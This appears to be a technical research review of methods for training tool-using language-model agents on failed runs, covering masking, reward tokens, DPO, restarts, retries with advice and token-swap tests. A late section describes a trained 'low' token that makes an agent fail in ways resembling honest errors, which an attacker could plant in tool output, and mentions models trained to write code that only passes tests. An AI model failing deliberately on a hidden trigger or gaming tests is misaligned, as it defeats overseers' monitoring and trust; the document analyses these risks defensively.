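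Better judges are hard to build. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tests several ways to find the faulty step in a failed run without access to the correct answer. With Qwen3.5-9B, the paper's own method found the step 47.6% of the time on one test set, versus 39.7% for the best prompting-only method.

Masking the successful runs as well lowered the JetBrains score from 32.2% to 29.4%, while masking mostly successful runs helped Tao and colleagues. Steps wrongly flagged as mistakes may explain the difference. An error message is good evidence that a call went wrong, but Claude was told to compare every step with the shortest correct path, so it may have flagged sensible exploration in runs that ended well.

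The weights don't have to be 0 or 1. *ABSeeker* (2026), which trains search agents on both successes and failures, turns a score $r_t$ for each step into a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(r_t - \beta)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the neutral score and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. This limits the damage from a borderline judgement, but the weight never reaches zero, so the model still imitates the worst steps a little. *SWE-MeM* (2026) applies masks in GRPO, which would otherwise reward every invalid tool call in a successful run.

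Besides masking, the JetBrains team considered cutting a run off at its first mistake, which would lose any later recovery, and deleting the mistakes, which would create histories that never happened. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) uses a more expensive approach, in which a stronger model writes a reflection and a correction after each error, and the error itself is masked.

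### Contrasting a success with a failure

Neither masking nor reward tokens directly lower the probability of a bad action. Contrastive methods do. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes a successful run $\tau^+$ and a failed run $\tau^-$ on the same task and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\pi_0(\tau^+)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\pi_0(\tau^-)} \right] \right)$$

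where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength. Only the gap between the two runs matters. The loss can fall while the successful run becomes less likely, as long as the failed run loses more. Developers therefore often add an ordinary SFT term on the successes.

Steps cancel out only if the two runs share them word for word, but steps that are merely similar are common. *STEP* (2025) shows pairs of runs from computer and phone tasks that follow much the same reasoning until one critical action, and warns that penalising the entire failed run also penalises its correct steps.

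Sarangi and Sinha work out when the combination of contrast and SFT beats success conditioning, which is what the high token computes in theory. For a single decision, their loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \delta + \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid h) - \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid h)\big)\Big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid h)\big]$$

with $a^+$ drawn from successful runs and $a^-$ from failed ones. The contrastive term stops pushing once the successful action leads by the margin $\delta$. The other term is SFT on the successes, and $\lambda$ is its weight. They also analyse a version that measures both probabilities relative to $\pi_0$, as DPO does.

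They prove that for one-step decisions, both versions are at least as good as success conditioning when $\delta$ and $\lambda$ are large enough, and strictly better if the actions that sometimes succeed also have different success rates. In the file task, both versions of the loss give the same result because the old policy tries mv and cp equally often.

| Margin $\delta$ | SFT weight $\lambda$ | Share of mv | Success rate |
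|---|---|---|---|
| Success conditioning | – | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| 4 | 10 | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 100 | 90.8% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 68.5% |

Always using mv would succeed 90% of the time, so a good setting captures most of the available gain. With a margin of 1, mv soon leads by enough to satisfy the pairs in which it succeeded and cp failed. The rare pairs in which cp succeeded by luck keep pushing the model toward cp. Raising $\lambda$ to 100 makes the loss almost pure imitation, so the guaranteed improvement is tiny.

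If each action either always succeeds or always fails, the contrast adds nothing, because success conditioning already gives failing actions zero probability. This is the case when a model writes a complete answer and a deterministic checker grades it. Like the earlier theorems, the one-step guarantee assumes unlimited data and model capacity.

### Why the guarantee fails over several steps

How good an agent's early choice is depends on what the agent does later, and training changes that later behavior. Suppose an agent can either guess where a file is, which works 60% of the time, or list the directory first. The old policy guesses and lists equally often, and after listing it picks the right file half the time, so it succeeds 55% of the time overall.

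In the old runs, guessing succeeded more often than listing. But conditioning on success also teaches the agent to pick the right file after listing, so listing then works every time. The success-conditioned policy guesses 54.5% of the time and succeeds 78.2% of the time. The combined loss with $\delta$ and $\lambda$ both set to 1 pushes the agent harder toward guessing, so it guesses 64.6% of the time and succeeds 74.1% of the time.

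A smaller margin would avoid the loss in this example, but Sarangi and Sinha construct a multi-step problem in which no margin and no finite SFT weight lets either version match success conditioning. However, they prove that the version relative to $\pi_0$ never does worse than the old policy, for any number of steps. Their multi-step problem shows only that the one-step guarantee doesn't carry over to agents, not that contrast usually hurts them.

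Their experiments, which involve no tool calls, support the one-step theorem. They trained a model to generate text identifiers for the passages that best answer a search query. Starting from a well-trained model with an average reward of 0.631, SFT on successes reached 0.695, DPO 0.651, DPO with SFT 0.657 and their own combined loss 0.723. Plain DPO did worse than SFT on successes alone, and contrasting successes with failures beat SFT only after they tuned the margin and weight.

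### Restarting from inside a failed run

Contrastive methods need a successful run to compare with a failed one, so on tasks where every run fails, some developers use the failures to find a run that succeeds. Lan and colleagues, who got poor results when they retested labelled failures, used GPT-4's failed runs this way. They restore the environment to five evenly spaced points in each run and let a smaller agent, Llama 3 8B, continue from there. If the smaller agent succeeds, GPT-4's actions up to that point were evidently of some use, and the combined run becomes a training example.

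Lan and colleagues also use this test to locate mistakes. If the agent succeeds from one point but fails from the next, they infer that GPT-4 did something harmful in between. They look for a successful run that passes through the bad situation and train only on the steps after it, so the agent learns to recover. In one failed shopping run, for instance, GPT-4 selects a table lamp when the customer wants a wall lamp, then goes back to the search page. The small agent could complete this task from the start but didn't go back when placed on the wrong product's page.

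A single attempt from each point is a noisy test. An agent with a 50% chance of success from both points would succeed from the earlier one and fail from the later one a quarter of the time, even if nothing harmful happened in between.

The table compares the method with others that start from the same GPT-4 data, by the percentage of test tasks completed.

| Training | New attempts by the agent | WebShop, large set | WebShop, small set | ScienceWorld |
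|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | None | 46.4 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| All runs, labelled | None | 37.2 | 40.4 | 54.0 |
| DPO | One per task and round | 42.0 | 37.8 | 57.5 |
| Successes plus the agent's own successes | Six per task and round | 53.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| Restarts from failed runs | Six per task and round | 58.4 | 46.8 | 68.5 |

Restarts are best compared with the agent that also made six new attempts per task, which they beat by 4.8 to 6.0 points. If the tests had 500 shopping tasks and 200 science tasks, as the rounding suggests, each lead is only 1.3 to 1.7 standard errors, but restarts led in all three comparisons. Adding failures from the weaker GPT-3.5, which meant more attempts, raised the WebShop scores further, to 62.0 and 50.0.

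DPO did worse than training on successes alone in all three columns. It beat training with labels in two, but it used new runs that training with labels did not. It also paired the agent's attempts with GPT-4's successes and left out GPT-4's failures, so the table doesn't show which method makes better use of the same failed run.

### Retrying with advice

Lv and colleagues object that masks and restarts both assume a mistake has a definite location. A coding agent may overlook a relevant file early on, then write a patch that is reasonable given what it has read, so no single step is clearly wrong. Their method, FailForge, has an agent study all the failed runs on a task, along with the test results and the correct patch, and write a short "skill". The skill describes when it applies, which principles to follow and pitfalls to avoid, and how to proceed. Another model rejects skills that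 give away the solution.

Kimi K2.6 then retries the task with the skill in its context. Lv and colleagues keep the first successful run, delete the skill from its record and add the run to the training set. The table shows results for the 832 tasks that Kimi had failed five times, and the SWE-bench Verified scores of two Qwen3.5 students.

| Five extra attempts | Tasks recovered | 4-billion student | 9-billion student |
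|---|---|---|---|
| Not made | – | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| Without advice | 119 | 63.0% | 66.4% |
| With a hint about the specific task | 352 | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| With a general skill | 218 | 66.2% | 67.2% |

Retrying without skills accounted for just over half of the smaller student's 6.6-point gain and 2.8 points of the larger student's 3.6-point gain. On a benchmark in several programming languages, each student's first-attempt score was the same whether or not the retries used skills. The skills therefore help, but by less than the total gains suggest. The retries used about 14 billion tokens. When the correct patch was unavailable, the smaller student's score fell from 66.2% to 64.2%.

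Hints recovered the most tasks but produced runs that were less useful for training than those produced with skills. This is a reason for caution about *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), where hints drawn from failed runs raised a teacher model's success rate from 23.5% to 69.3% on 12 satellite-image tasks. That increase doesn't measure how much a student learns from the successful runs.

### Building new tasks from failures

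*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses failures to decide what the agent should practise next. During reinforcement learning, the language model Kimi K3 reads the agent's failed runs and describes each recurring mistake. In one example, a bank customer miscalculates their cash back and insists the total is right, and the agent gives in and files a dispute. Kimi then writes new tasks that invite the same mistake, such as one where a customer insists on something else that is impossible. If the agent never solves a task, Kimi writes an easier one around the step that goes wrong. A program runs each reference solution to check that it works.

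SENTINEL, like RC-GRPO's low-reward tokens, is meant to avoid groups of runs that all get the same reward. It changes the task instead of asking the agent to fail, so what the agent learns applies directly to the behaviour it will use. On airline tasks, the share of groups with mixed outcomes rose from 43.0% under plain GRPO to 56.7% with SENTINEL.

Test scores rose by 2.5 to 5.0 points over GRPO in four comparisons. On banking tasks, the larger model went from 55.8% to 60.8%. When Kimi wrote new tasks without access to the failed runs, the score fell back to 55.8%, which suggests that diagnosing failures matters more than adding tasks. But the evidence is thin. The banking percentages are consistent with 40 test tasks attempted three times each, so five points would be six attempts out of 120. Wang, Lu and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each training run.

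### What each method needs

Reward tokens ask the least of the developer. The table lists what each method needs in addition to recorded runs.

| Method | Final score | Step-level information | Success and failure on the same task | New runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tokens | Yes | No | No | No |
| Masking by error message | To select runs | Error logs | No | No |
| Masking by a judge | To separate successes from failures | A capable model | No | No |
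| Contrast | Yes | No | Yes | Only if pairs are missing |
| Restarts | Yes | No | No | Yes, from saved states |
| Retries with advice | Yes | A diagnosis of the whole run | No | Yes |
| New tasks | Yes, including for each new task | A diagnosis of the whole run | No | Yes, throughout training |

A developer with old logs and no working environment can choose only among using reward tokens, masking parts of failed runs, and contrasting failed runs with successful ones. Contrasting drops every task that has no successful run in the logs. Masking based on error messages takes almost no extra work and suits coding agents, whose mistakes often cause errors. It helps little when an agent calls the wrong function but the call doesn't cause an error. If the environment still runs, methods that turn failures into new successes give the strongest results, although much of their gain comes from the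 new attempts.

### Tokens against masks

No published study appears to compare reward tokens with masking on the same agent runs. The two can be compared indirectly, because several experiments measured the gain from one method or the other over training on the same runs without it. Labels added 0 to 3.4 points in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues, and masks added 0.9 to 3.7 points in the coding experiments. These ranges overlap, and the experiments used different tasks, models and amounts of training.

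The JetBrains data would suit a direct test because the runs are public and the step labels are easy to produce. One model could train on only the successful runs, one on all runs with reward tokens, one on all runs with masks, and one on all runs with both, each for the same number of updates. Because scores vary between random seeds, detecting a one-point difference would take about eight training runs per method.

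## Does the token change behaviour at test time?

Training on labelled failures can improve an agent even if the token has no effect on its choices, so a good score with the high token doesn't show that the token steers the agent. A developer can check this with a token-swap test, which compares one trained model's results on the same tasks with the high token, the low token and no token.

### What the agent studies measured

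No published study of a tool-using language model appears to include this test. Wang and colleagues prompt their trained agents only for correct answers, as they did in the preprint of the same work, *Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), including its first version. The robot models in *LEAF* also always received the success label.

Zhong and colleagues report RC-GRPO's scores only with the high token and only after reinforcement learning. They don't report how often Qwen succeeded with the low token, or how much its success rate differed between the two tokens at the end of the first stage, when the difference should have been largest. Their explanation of the second stage assumes that this difference exists.

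The preprint has more comparisons between labelled and unlabelled failures than the conference paper, including some with a 13-billion-parameter model. The table lists these with the other evidence on labels.

| Test | Model size | Successes only | Unlabelled failures added | Labelled failures added | Gain from label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 2,000 successes | 7B | 55.90 | 63.39 | 64.64 | 1.25 |
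| Mathematics, 5,000 successes | 7B | 64.17 | 64.95 | 67.42 | 2.47 |
| Mathematics, 2,000 successes | 13B | 65.18 | 66.53 | 67.74 | 1.21 |
| Mathematics, 5,000 successes | 13B | 70.76 | 69.10 | 71.28 | 2.18 |
| HotpotQA, F1 | 7B | 36.41 | 40.96 | 41.37 | 0.41 |
| HotpotQA, F1 | 13B | 36.95 | 42.47 | 42.45 | −0.02 |
| StrategyQA | 13B | 53.40 | 61.80 | 64.60 | 2.80 |

In mathematics, the label helped most when there were many successes and when training on the failures added little or did harm. This would be expected if the label makes the model less likely to repeat some of the bad habits it learned from failures when it is prompted for a correct answer. On HotpotQA, where each score is the mean of five runs, a single failure label made almost no difference.

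These comparisons still can't show that the label changes behaviour at test time, because the labelled and unlabelled models differ in both their training and their test prompts. In Wang and colleagues' worked example, the labelled agent has to generate a "correct" solution path, while the other two have to generate a solution path. Part of the label's gain could therefore come from the prompt's wording. Testing the labelled agent without the word "correct" would show how much.

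### One bit for a whole run

There is a simple reason why a model might learn to use the token only weakly. Suppose half the training runs are successes. The token then carries one bit of information, or $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in the units of the training loss. However long the run is, knowing the token can't lower the expected loss on the agent's text by more than that:

$$\sum_{t} I(a_t;\, r \mid h_t) \;\le\; H(r) = \ln 2$$

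Here $I(a_t; r \mid h_t)$ is how much the token $r$ reduces the lowest achievable loss on action $a_t$, given the history $h_t$, and $H(r)$ is the uncertainty about the token before the run begins. Over 2,000 tokens of agent text, the reduction averages at most 0.00035 per token. The coding models that Han trained had an average loss of about 0.48, more than a thousand times as large. Fine-tuning can learn from a signal this small, especially if it is concentrated in a few decisions, such as whether to use `mv` or `cp`, but most of the training signal is unrelated to the token.

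As a run goes on, the history also reveals much of the information in the token. If the first few calls already indicate with 95% certainty that a run will fail, the token can lower the total loss on the rest of the run by at most 0.20 nats, so the model can do nearly as well by continuing in the style of the history. This weakens the effect of the high token at test time after an early mistake, because thousands of tokens of history may then resemble a failed run, while only one token near the start indicates a successful one.

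An agent also needs some knowledge to fail on request. For example, to choose the wrong product in an online shop after the low token, it has to know which product is wrong. On the training tasks it can memorise the choices that went with each token, but on new tasks a weak agent can reproduce only the general features of failed runs, such as invalid calls or stopping too soon. The gap between the tokens may therefore be large on familiar tasks and small on new ones, so a developer should run the token-swap test on tasks outside the training set.

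### Why the difference may fade during reinforcement learning

The second stage of RC-GRPO rewards success after either token. Suppose a task depends on a single choice, which the model gets right with probability $\mu$ after a given token. In a large group with equal numbers of high and low tokens, the average push towards the right choice after that token is proportional to

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}$$

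where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the rewards in the group and is the same for both tokens. The push is strongest when $\mu$ is one half and becomes very small when the model is nearly always right. A model that starts at 82% after the high token and 18% after the low one then develops as follows, if the two tokens share no parameters and nothing else holds the model back.

| Success after the low token | Success after the high token | Gap |
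|---|---|---|
| 18% | 82% | 64 points |
| 50% | 91% | 41 points |
| 82% | 94% | 12 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

The low-token policy catches up because it has more left to learn.

RC-GRPO does have a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its first-stage version. Zhong and colleagues set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0.1. For a reward of 0 or 1, training to the optimum of the reward minus this penalty would multiply the odds of success after each token by

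$$e^{1/\beta} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

A success rate of 18% under the low token would rise to 99.98%, and one of 1% to 99.6%. GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which favours success even more strongly. So at this weight the penalty slows the convergence of the two policies, but it can't keep them apart for long on a task that the low-token policy sometimes solves, unless training stops soon enough.

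The training logs don't show how far this went. In the last 70 steps of the best Qwen run, the KL divergence from the first-stage model was 0.0010. If that is the total over an agent run, reinforcement learning can have changed the success rate on the training tasks by at most about three percentage points after either reward token, and nearly all of the model's ability would date from the first stage. More likely, it follows the usual convention and is an average per token of text. In that case, for agent runs with 500 tokens of agent text, the success rate after the low-reward token could have risen from 18% to as much as about 83%. Evaluating the model with the low-reward token before and after the second stage would measure the change directly.

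### Token swaps in other settings

Older experiments in simulated control did vary the requested outcome, with mixed results. In the original Decision Transformer work from 2021, the model's returns rose with the requested returns and matched them closely on some tasks. Emmons and colleagues found a much rougher relationship in the same year. Their data for a simulated walking robot came from a mediocre policy and an expert one. On a scale where the expert scores 100, a target of 100 produced a return of 70, and a target of 110 produced 105. Targets between the two policies' levels did not produce intermediate returns. The trained model reproduced either the mediocre behaviour or the expert behaviour, and it was hard to predict which one a given target would produce. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for each task, with values from 40 to 110.

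Their maze experiments are closer to a pass-or-fail agent task. A simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal, and the reward is 1 if it gets there and 0 otherwise. The table gives average scores over the four data sets with medium or large mazes.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating all runs, no label | 0.0 |
| Decision Transformer, conditioned on return | 0.5 |
| Simple network, conditioned on return | 4.9 |
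| Imitating successful runs only | 35.4 |
| Simple network, conditioned on the goal's location | 48.7 |

Here the return-conditioned models gained almost nothing from the label, though in theory a model that makes full use of a success label should do as well as one that imitates only the successes. The target return was a number that depends on the time left, not one of two fixed tokens, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But the runs clearly contained the successful behaviour, since imitating the successes worked, and conditioning on a high return failed to produce it. Conditioning on a target location worked much better, perhaps because a location is more informative about the next action than a return is.

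Conditioning on a target return can even reduce performance. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the return-conditioned network of Emmons and colleagues averaged 1.0 when given a target of 110, while imitation without any label averaged 51.5.

For language models, the early evidence is stronger but less direct. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues got far less toxic text from a model prompted with the good token than from an ordinary model, but this comparison again combines the effect of labelled training with the effect of the prompt. OpenChat, a chat model from the same year, comes closer to a proper swap. Its developers trained it on conversations with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, marked each conversation with its source, and found that the finished model did worse when they used the GPT-3.5 mark at test time. The mark changed the model's behaviour, but it identified the author of the text rather than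 the outcome, so OpenChat shows that a model can learn to imitate two authors on demand. The RC-GRPO data are ambiguous in the same way.

A few tokens can change a model's behaviour even without special training. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that normally reasons at length before it answers. On factual questions, they started its reasoning with about the first three tokens of a direct answer from a sister model. The median response shrank from 1,128 tokens to 477, and accuracy rose from 18.9% to 20.7%. The mean fell only from 1,255 to 891, so many responses must have stayed long. These tokens could also influence the model more easily than a reward token can, because they came directly before the text they influenced and began an answer that the model could simply continue. A reward token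 is in the user's message and doesn't resemble either a successful or a failed run.

A model's behaviour can also change when its success rate does not. After Dilkes and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with their added strategy instructions, it solved 11.8% of hard mathematics problems per attempt both with and without the instructions. But when given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 50.8% of the problems with the instructions and 47.5% without them. The instructions changed which solutions the model tried, which one attempt per problem would not have shown. The 4-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern, solving 61.7% with the instructions and 64.2% without them. Equal scores after the high and low reward tokens therefore don't prove that a model ignores the tokens.

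### Behaviour that escapes its label

A low token is supposed to confine bad behaviour to prompts that contain it. How well it does so can be expressed as the share of the damage from unlabelled failures that remains when the failures have labels and the prompt asks for success:

$$L = \frac{x_{\text{labelled}} - x_{\text{successes only}}}{x_{\text{unlabelled}} - x_{\text{successes only}}}$$

Here $x$ is any measure that unlabelled failures make worse. A value of 0 means the label completely contains the damage, and 1 means it contains none of it. The results above give three estimates.

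| Measure | Source | Successes only | Unlabelled | Labelled | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid tool calls, school mathematics | Wang and colleagues | 3.58% | 10.47% | 7.90% | 63% |
| Tasks completed, WebShop, large set | Lan and colleagues | 46.4% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 100% |
| Tasks completed, ScienceWorld | Lan and colleagues | 61.0% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 88% |

The last two figures are imprecise because one percentage point of success rate is only a few tasks. All three may also partly reflect differences in the amount of training. Even so, they all indicate that most of the damage still occurred.

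Research on inoculation prompting is more hopeful about containment. A developer who has to train on data with an unwanted trait adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trait, then leaves it out at test time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model answered in English at test time, but still in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on several unwanted behaviours, including writing code only to pass the given tests. They found that instructions worked better if they brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before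 training.

If this explanation is right, the choice of reward token matters. A new special token has no effect on a model before training, so at first it can't make a failed run less surprising, and early training would change the model's general behaviour. A sentence asking for an incorrect solution should do more to confine what the model learns from failures to prompts that include that sentence. But the label experiment by Wang and colleagues doesn't support that prediction, since random strings scored as well as accurate descriptions. One possible reason is that "incorrect" describes the outcome but not the behaviour. The instruction "always answer in Spanish" specifies what to do, whereas there are countless ways to answer a question incorrectly.

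Inoculation depends on an instruction that can already bring out the trait. Even then, some of the trait can still appear without the instruction, and a similar instruction at test time can bring it back because the technique doesn't remove the behaviour from the model.

Researchers can use reinforcement learning to make a model show a behaviour without the prompt that used to trigger it. After their experiment with direct-answer tokens, Mao and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on a mixture of ordinary responses and ones that began with these tokens, and rewarded correct answers. In tests without the added tokens, accuracy on factual questions rose from 18.9% to 28.3%, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was 81.5%, compared with 80.5% before. The model had learned to start with a direct answer and then check it, but only on factual questions.

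Their method trains the model to produce the prompted responses from the plain question. Relying on shared parameters to carry the behaviour over seems less effective. When Dilkes and colleagues used reinforcement learning with strategy instructions but without this copying step, the gain without the instructions was 0.005 on a baseline of 0.244 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.018). Copying only the correct responses raised the gain to 0.012. Copying all the responses, including wrong ones, left the model 12.9% below the baseline, although they tried that with only one training run. Developers who want the high-token behaviour without a token could train the model in the same way, using only runs that passed the checker.

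### An agent that can be asked to fail

If the low token works, the developer has trained an agent with a token that makes it fail. This differs from an ordinary agent following a request to do bad work, because the failures in the training data are mistakes from real runs and look like honest errors. If the agent copies the report from a failed run after the low token, someone reading the log would see a plausible mistake.

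The label could end up in a prompt where it doesn't belong. A user might type it, but a tool-using agent also reads web pages, files and the output of other programs, any of which could contain the label by accident or because an attacker put it there. Software that removes a special token from user messages therefore has to check tool results too. If the label is an ordinary sentence, no such filter is reliable, because a paraphrase might have the same effect.

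A developer could also use the low token to generate realistic failed runs and test whether a checker or monitoring system catches them. Before releasing the agent, though, the developer may want the token to have no effect. Reinforcement learning that rewards success after the low token tends to weaken the token's effect. This reduces the variety of rewards that RC-GRPO relies on, but it would be useful at the end of training. The developer should then measure the success rate after the low token on new tasks to check whether the behaviour is gone.

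### A decisive test

One model should produce all the training runs, with equal numbers of successes and failures from each task, so that the token indicates only whether a run succeeded, not which model produced it or how hard the task was.

To make the control prompts fair, about a tenth of the training runs should have no token, and another tenth should have a meaningless token that the developer attaches to successes and failures at random. If the model had never seen the meaningless token, the token's novelty alone might change the agent's behaviour.

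At test time, the same trained model attempts each new task with each of the four prompts, from the same starting state and with the same random seeds. Because all four prompts use one model, the amount of training, batch size and data mixture are the same, which is not guaranteed when comparing separately trained models. The success rates below are invented to show how to read the results.

| High | Low | None | Meaningless | Interpretation |
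|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% | The tokens steer the agent in both directions |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% | The low token causes failures, but the high token adds nothing |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | The tokens don't affect success, so any gain came from training |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 70% | The agent does better when any token is present |

To detect changes that don't affect success, the developer should also measure how far the two distributions of runs differ. A suitable measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

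$$J = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{r \in \{\text{high},\, \text{low}\}} \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim r} \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid r)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\pi_\theta(\tau \mid \text{high}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_\theta(\tau \mid \text{low})} \right]$$

The developer samples runs with each token at a temperature of 1, then computes the probability of the agent's text in each run under both tokens. The probabilities of the tool outputs cancel because the tools respond to the same calls in the same way under either token. $J$ is 0 if the token makes no difference and $\ln 2$ if no run can occur under both tokens. For the choice between mv and cp in the file example, $J$ is 0.37. The success rates under the two tokens can differ by at most $\sqrt{2J}$, so if $J$ is 0.005, they differ by at most ten percentage points.

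A large $J$ doesn't show that the token affects success, because the two kinds of run might differ only in their wording. Computing the difference at each step, on the same recorded histories, shows where it arises. The agent has learned something about the task if the tokens mainly change its choice of function, and a style if they mainly change its opening sentence. Russo's measure of policy change is similar, but it compares the model before and after training rather than the same model under two prompts.

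The number of tasks depends on the smallest gap worth detecting. As in the McNemar test, only tasks with different outcomes after the two tokens count as evidence. If $d$ is the share of such tasks and $\delta$ is the true gap in success rates, an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level requires about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

independent tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds only with the high token on 20% of tasks and only with the low token on 10%. Then $d$ is 0.30, $\delta$ is 0.10 and $n$ is 233.

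The multi-turn tasks in BFCL aren't independent, since each scenario has four variants. If the differences between tokens have a correlation of 0.3 within a scenario, the required number of tasks rises by a factor of $1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$, to 443 tasks or about 111 whole scenarios. With four prompts per task, that is roughly 1,800 runs, about 0.4% of the number that RC-GRPO's second stage probably used. Showing that a gap is negligible, with a 95% interval of five points on either side of zero, would require 876 tasks under the same assumptions. The benchmark has fewer tasks than that, so each task would need several attempts per prompt.

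A large gap would be much easier to find. If the high token raised the success rate by 30 points and the outcomes differed on 40% of tasks, 33 independent tasks would be enough. Zhong and colleagues' explanation works best when the gap between the tokens is large, and their 80 test tasks could have revealed a 30-point gap. Running the first-stage model on those tasks once with each token would take 160 runs. Repeating this at several points during reinforcement learning would show whether the gap fades.
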